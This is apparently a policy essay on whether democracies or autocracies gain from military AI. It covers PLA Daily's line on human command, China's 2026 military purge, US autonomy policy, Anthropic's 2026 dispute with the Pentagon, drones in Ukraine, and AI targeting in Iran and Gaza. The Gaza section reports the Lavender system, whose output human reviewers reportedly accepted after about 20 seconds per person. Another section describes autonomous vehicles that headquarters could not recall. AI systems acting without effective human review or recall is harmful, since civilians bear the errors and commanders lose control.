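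Bresnick doesn't claim that these authors influence policy or know about the PLA's most secret work. His search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability" alongside AI, which probably turned up more articles about danger than a general search would have. That may help explain why Wang and colleagues, who reviewed later and broader PLA writing, found little attention to uncontrolled AI. The articles also predate most of the progress in language models, so some of their technical complaints are out of date. The articles are still evidence against the idea that Chinese experts would automatically trust a machine over a person.

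### What PLA Daily tells commanders

PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, regularly assures its readers that human commanders will keep the final say over AI. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, counted how often it does this. He used keywords to select about 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control from more than 145,000 published between January 2018 and June 2026, then searched them for phrases that gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it.

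| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Affirmations per 100 AI articles | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.3 times |

The last row is the second row divided by the first. Affirmations became somewhat more common relative to AI coverage, but most of the increase in their number reflects the growth of that coverage. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the share of those articles affirming the commander's authority can have risen only slightly. Affirmations have kept pace with the PLA's enthusiasm for AI, but the figures don't show a growing backlash against machines.

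A keyword search can't distinguish a stock formula from a serious argument. PLA Daily is also an official newspaper and prints only authorized material. Lim accepts that the counts show the position the institution has approved, not what its officers privately believe.

The position is also ambiguous. It rules out replacing commanders with machines, but it would allow a general in Beijing to use AI to direct a single company in place of its captain, because the general would still be a human commander with final authority. Writers in the newspaper usually justify the position in professional terms, saying that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim found such operational arguments more than 20 times as often as arguments about Party control, though he warns that professional language can serve political ends. The Party may want a person to be responsible because it can't punish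 an algorithm.

### The purge of the Central Military Commission

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. It accused them of serious violations of discipline and law. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Of the six officers Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remained, and he had spent his career in discipline inspection and had never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

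Lim argues that Xi could have filled the commission's empty seats at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee. Because Xi had not done so by August 2026, Lim infers that he either accepts weaker readiness for the sake of loyalty or considers the commission increasingly ceremonial, since he commands through his own staff. Lim thinks the purges and the turn to AI both stem from Xi's distrust of his commanders, and that Xi hopes machines can make up for those he has removed. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul made part of this argument in Foreign Affairs in March 2026, using PLA procurement requests to suggest that China's leaders might look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

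The timing only weakly supports this theory. Xi called for faster development of an intelligent military in 2017, long before these removals, and the five incapables would give the PLA a reason to buy decision aids even without a purge. Nobody outside the leadership knows exactly why Zhang and Liu were removed. Some analysts think they clashed with Xi over how fast the PLA could modernize. Lim reports that Joel Wuthnow expects the disruption to be temporary and sees more danger in the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders may lack the standing to challenge Xi's optimism about war.

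Lim also treats the newspaper's articles as evidence that the PLA rejects the substitution Xi is imposing on it. But Xi chairs the commission that publishes the newspaper, so he could presumably change its editorial line. He may see no conflict between using AI to advise a depleted command and keeping officers who answer for the result.

Lim is more convincing on how a purge could damage AI systems. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report that their units are ready when they are not. If software that advises commanders uses those false reports, its recommendations will reflect them and may look more reliable than the reports did. The risk is greatest for systems that use readiness, logistics or personnel records, and much smaller for those that work mainly from sensor data, such as systems that track submarines.

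The commission knows about false reporting. Its disciplinary rules of late 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found about 340 PLA Daily articles that link AI to data quality or management. Lim also found 24 articles in the first half of 2026 that mentioned data fabrication, up from six in all of 2025. None connected fear of the purges to bad data for military AI, but this would be hard to publish in the commission's own newspaper, so we can't infer whether officers have noticed the problem. There is no public case of a PLA system failing for this reason.

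### When a unit loses contact with headquarters

Suppose a company of soldiers has orders to seize a bridge by dawn so that a brigade can cross a river. On the way, jamming cuts its link to headquarters, and it arrives to find that the enemy has destroyed the bridge. Several Chinese writers in Bresnick's review worried about this kind of isolation, because jamming can cut drones off from their ground stations and parts of the PLA depend on fragile data links. What the company does next depends on how the army has set up its command.

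Under **centralized AI command**, software at headquarters combines reports from every unit and recommends a plan, and senior officers send out the orders. While communications work, this may be the best of the three arrangements, since headquarters can see the whole river and coordinate artillery, drones and engineers. If communications fail, headquarters doesn't know the bridge is gone, and the captain is left with an order he can't carry out and will wait if he has learned never to act without permission.

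Under **mission command with AI support**, the captain knows that the purpose is to get the brigade across. He can use a small drone and software on his own equipment to look for a shallow crossing. He may still choose badly if his maps are old, or he may move into the path of friendly artillery. Mission command also requires years of training and superiors who will forgive a reasonable mistake, which is difficult in an army going through a purge.

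Uncrewed autonomous vehicles carry on without a captain when they lose contact with headquarters. If a bridge has been destroyed, they may find another crossing faster than a captain would, provided their designers planned for that situation. But if refugees are using the crossing, the vehicles might mistake them for soldiers, or stop because their instructions don't cover the case. Headquarters also couldn't recall the vehicles if a ceasefire began. It couldn't reach a captain either, but he might notice that the shooting had stopped.

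The first arrangement gives a ruler the most control but copes worst with jamming. The other two would keep working without contact, but he would have to trust a captain or a machine that he couldn't supervise. Some of the Chinese authors recommended more autonomy as an answer to jamming. Others wanted networks that could reorganize themselves when links failed, and a ruler who fears both his captains and his machines has good reason to prefer such networks. They would sometimes restore contact, but an enemy would keep trying to break it.

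A democracy doesn't get the second arrangement automatically. Its generals can also use AI to watch and direct small units, and its politicians may encourage them because one mistaken strike can become a national scandal. The network that Work described in 2015 would have given a commander a great deal of central control. If a salvo of missiles met an unexpected defence, one missile would report back, software would suggest a response, and a mission commander would change the instructions for the next salvo. He also wanted one commander to direct a swarm of drones, instead of several operators controlling each drone. He acknowledged that many people in the Pentagon doubted they could perfect such a network or protect it from attack. A US commander used to controlling units this way could leave his captains with little practice in making their own decisions.

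## Legal limits, company refusals and the record of recent wars

The legal and ethical limits on military AI come from different sources. The law of war binds every state, a government's own rules bind only its own forces, and a company's terms bind only its customers. People who argue that restraint handicaps democracies usually treat these limits as a single burden.

### The law of war and Pentagon policy

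The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions before they strike. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, but these rules forbid particular uses, such as sending a drone that can't tell soldiers from farmers into a village. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its members to review the legality of new weapons, which takes some time. The United States, unlike China and Russia, is not a member, but the Pentagon carries out its own legal reviews.

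The law formally restricts autocracies at least as much as democracies, though commanders in democracies are more likely to have to answer to courts, legislatures or the press, and may move more slowly as a result. But some legal requirements also make weapons more useful, since a weapon that misidentifies people wastes ammunition and may hit its own side.

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated by the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires senior officials to approve most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before fielding, but allows a waiver for urgent military need. People often mistake it for a ban on such weapons. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive is meant to ensure that weapons work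 as intended, stay within a set area, can be shut off and resist enemy tampering.

The 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make. Experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits and made the process easier to follow. The policy therefore probably delays some weapons, forbids very few outright, and aims to make weapons more reliable. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, so it is hard to judge how well the policy does any of this.

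In memorandum NSPM-11, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that rushed changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident there, and that an enemy might cause such an accident by tampering with a hastily fielded system. He cited no actual incident, but if he is right, testing helps protect a network of allies that China would find hard to match.

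The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. But a president ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's policy with one memorandum, so a democracy's limits on itself can change quickly when its leaders think they are too burdensome.

### Google's withdrawal and Anthropic's refusal

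In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop working on the Pentagon's Project Maven. Google let its contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon made a later version, the Maven Smart System, a formal programme and the effective backbone of its plan to connect sensors and weapons across the services. Google's withdrawal kept the company out of the project for a time but did not stop the military from getting the technology.

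Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon when their 2026 dispute began. It had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following timeline from a later court opinion. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar terms, and Amodei refused.

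Fortune (2026) reported that Trump then ordered the whole federal government to stop working with Anthropic and accused the company of endangering troops. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts reached conflicting results. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had ample support for its view of the risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government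 punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

Both disputes show that a company can forbid only the use of its own product, so the Pentagon can buy another model. NSPM-11 also makes refusal more expensive for every supplier because, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), it orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how it uses their products.

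Company terms can cause delay because replacing software that thousands of people use takes time. In Anthropic's case, however, the disruption came from the government's decision to remove Claude altogether. The disputed terms had still allowed the government to use the model for intelligence analysis, simulation and much else. The Pentagon's supporters can reply that a supplier who objects to one use today may object to another during a war. CSIS similarly argues that the government should own the software that directs its drones, so that no chief executive's decision can affect it.

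Regime type matters here, because it is hard to imagine a Chinese company publicly refusing its military and then suing it when the Party has the power to direct firms. But the American government also punished the American company that refused, so the practical difference depends partly on how the courts finally rule.

### Why AI company leaders want democracies ahead

Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms but argued for military AI. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chains, limit its rivals' access to chips and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then share AI's benefits with countries that joined it.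 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in the Washington Post in 2024 that the United States and its allies had to lead in AI because authoritarian governments would otherwise use it to strengthen their power.

Arms companies and their investors have made a simpler version of the case. The German firm Helsing describes its mission as "artificial intelligence to serve our democracies", and the investor David Ulevitch has said that "democracy demands a sword". *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?*, a critical essay in Just Security from about 2023, cites both and argues that the case depends on three doubtful assumptions: that AI will decide wars between major powers, that it will make war more humane, and that democracies can easily control its dangers at home. The essay also points out that the people who make this case stand to profit from it.

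The essay's doubts about AI's military usefulness are now its least convincing point, because target-recognition software is common on Ukrainian drones. There is more support for its point that the best answer to AI may not be more AI. Russian jammers stopped many Ukrainian drones without any AI, though jamming has also pushed both armies toward drones that need less contact with an operator. The third assumption matters most for the question of regime type. The essay accepts that democratic oversight is slow and probably puts democracies behind, but argues that giving it up would undermine the weapons' purpose.

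Amodei's company says democracies must win, but it restricts the Pentagon's use of its product in two ways, for different reasons. Amodei calls today's best models "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", a reason that would disappear if the models improved. He opposes mass surveillance of Americans because he thinks it is incompatible with democratic values, however well the software works. The surveillance restriction would hardly weaken an army on the battlefield, but the weapons restriction could weaken it more if a rival's less reliable systems turned out to be good enough.

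Neither justification settles who should decide. An elected government has a stronger claim than a company to weigh military risks for the country, but the company may know more about how its model fails. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 more than 100 Google employees asked for limits similar to those Amodei wants on the military's use of Gemini, Google's AI model.

### Russia and Ukraine

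The war in Ukraine is the best available test, because a democracy and an autocracy have been adapting to each other in combat since 2022. CSIS estimates that drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Most still need a person at the controls. A strike by one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds and a commander who approves the attack.

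Software that recognizes targets or helps with navigation is routine in Ukraine, but Russia has come closest to a drone that can carry out a whole mission on its own. CSIS describes Russia's V2U as fully autonomous and says Russia developed it without the West's ethical or regulatory limits. This is the best evidence in the war for an autocratic advantage, but CSIS is inconsistent about whether anyone has fielded such a system. It says in one place that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It also gives no figures for how often the V2U finds the right target. Heavy jamming also gives both countries a reason to build such a drone.

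Ukraine began using battlefield data before Russia did. Its Delta system started in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' reports, helps units avoid hitting friendly drones, and uses AI to analyse live video. Russian military theorists have named Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, and Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. Ukrainians have also saved much of their drone footage for training AI. OCHI, a system that collects video from drone crews, had gathered two million hours by late 2024, its founder told Reuters.

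Ukraine has also found a quick way to buy drones. Units earn points for strikes confirmed on video and spend the points in an online market, so the drones that work attract more orders and the government gets more data. Russia has often been better at scale. It was the first to use large numbers of drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block, and it set up a specialist drone centre, Rubicon, whose methods it spread to other units. In October 2025 it sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles against Ukrainian cities. Most Shaheds fly to fixed coordinates, so the number launched reflects industrial output more than AI.

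The record on command fits neither side of the debate well. CSIS reports that Russia has largely shelved a top-down command network it had worked on for 20 years, in favour of tools that grew out of the needs of front-line units. One of these, Glaz/Groza, came from civilians, as Ukraine's Delta did. One might expect a distrustful autocracy to build a system that lets generals direct every unit instead. The Pentagon, meanwhile, tends to start with a grand plan to connect everything and then spend years trying to get it to the troops.

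Several other causes could explain these results. Ukraine was short of shells and soldiers, which made cheap drones attractive, and its allies supplied money, satellite communications and intelligence. Russia has a much larger population and arms industry, and it has also used Iran's Shahed drone design and Chinese parts. Ukraine is also an imperfect example of a democracy at war, since it has postponed elections under martial law.

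Military need seems to explain how soon countries set up organisations for unmanned forces better than regime type does. Ukraine created a separate branch for them in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. The United States, which had more money than either but faced less danger, announced a comparable headquarters only in September 2026. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo that Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

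### American targeting in Iran and Israeli targeting in Gaza

Two other recent wars suggest that democracies can adopt AI quickly when they want to. According to press reports, American forces used the Maven Smart System, with Claude built in, to select targets when planning the 2026 air campaign against Iran. The Russian state agency Sputnik relayed these reports in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a story on the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine. Under the doctrine, people reportedly initiate actions for now, but a later move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control is allowed. The reports give no error rate for Maven's suggestions, so they are evidence of fast adoption but not of accuracy.

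The campaign also showed why a democracy might want more automation. After a US F-15E went down over Iran on 2 April, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. CSIS uses the case to argue for sending machines rather than people into the most dangerous places.

Israel's war in Gaza provides more evidence on error. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual Palestinians were to be militants. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war and that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly checking that the target was a man. They also said that the army had approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding the system wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied that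 it used AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, human review did little to improve the decisions, because the reviewers mostly accepted the machine's output. The case also suggests a limit to the argument that outside scrutiny makes a democracy's weapons more reliable. Journalists told the public about the errors only after months of use, and the army already knew about them. Scrutiny can help citizens and courts object to the number of mistakes a military will accept, but it does less to improve reliability if commanders have decided that speed matters more.

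### Comparisons across many countries

A statistical comparison of many countries could help separate the effect of regime type from the effects of wealth, danger and size. *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a preprint, directly addresses the regime-type debate. Military advantage is hard to test this way because governments rarely reveal how many of their units use AI or how well it works, so researchers would have to count national strategies, papers or weapons purchases instead. We would also learn little about China from an average across all autocracies, because it has far more money and engineers than most of the others.

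### The US–China understanding of November 2026

If China and the United States accepted the same limits, restraint would be less of a handicap to either. They have made some progress. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

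Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first statement is broader because it covers all military decisions that use AI, not only major actions. Under the narrower one, each country could still let a drone choose its own target in a small attack.

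Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. In its account of the talks, China called more generally for keeping AI under human control, much as PLA Daily already does. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the meeting included the agreement Bessent described.
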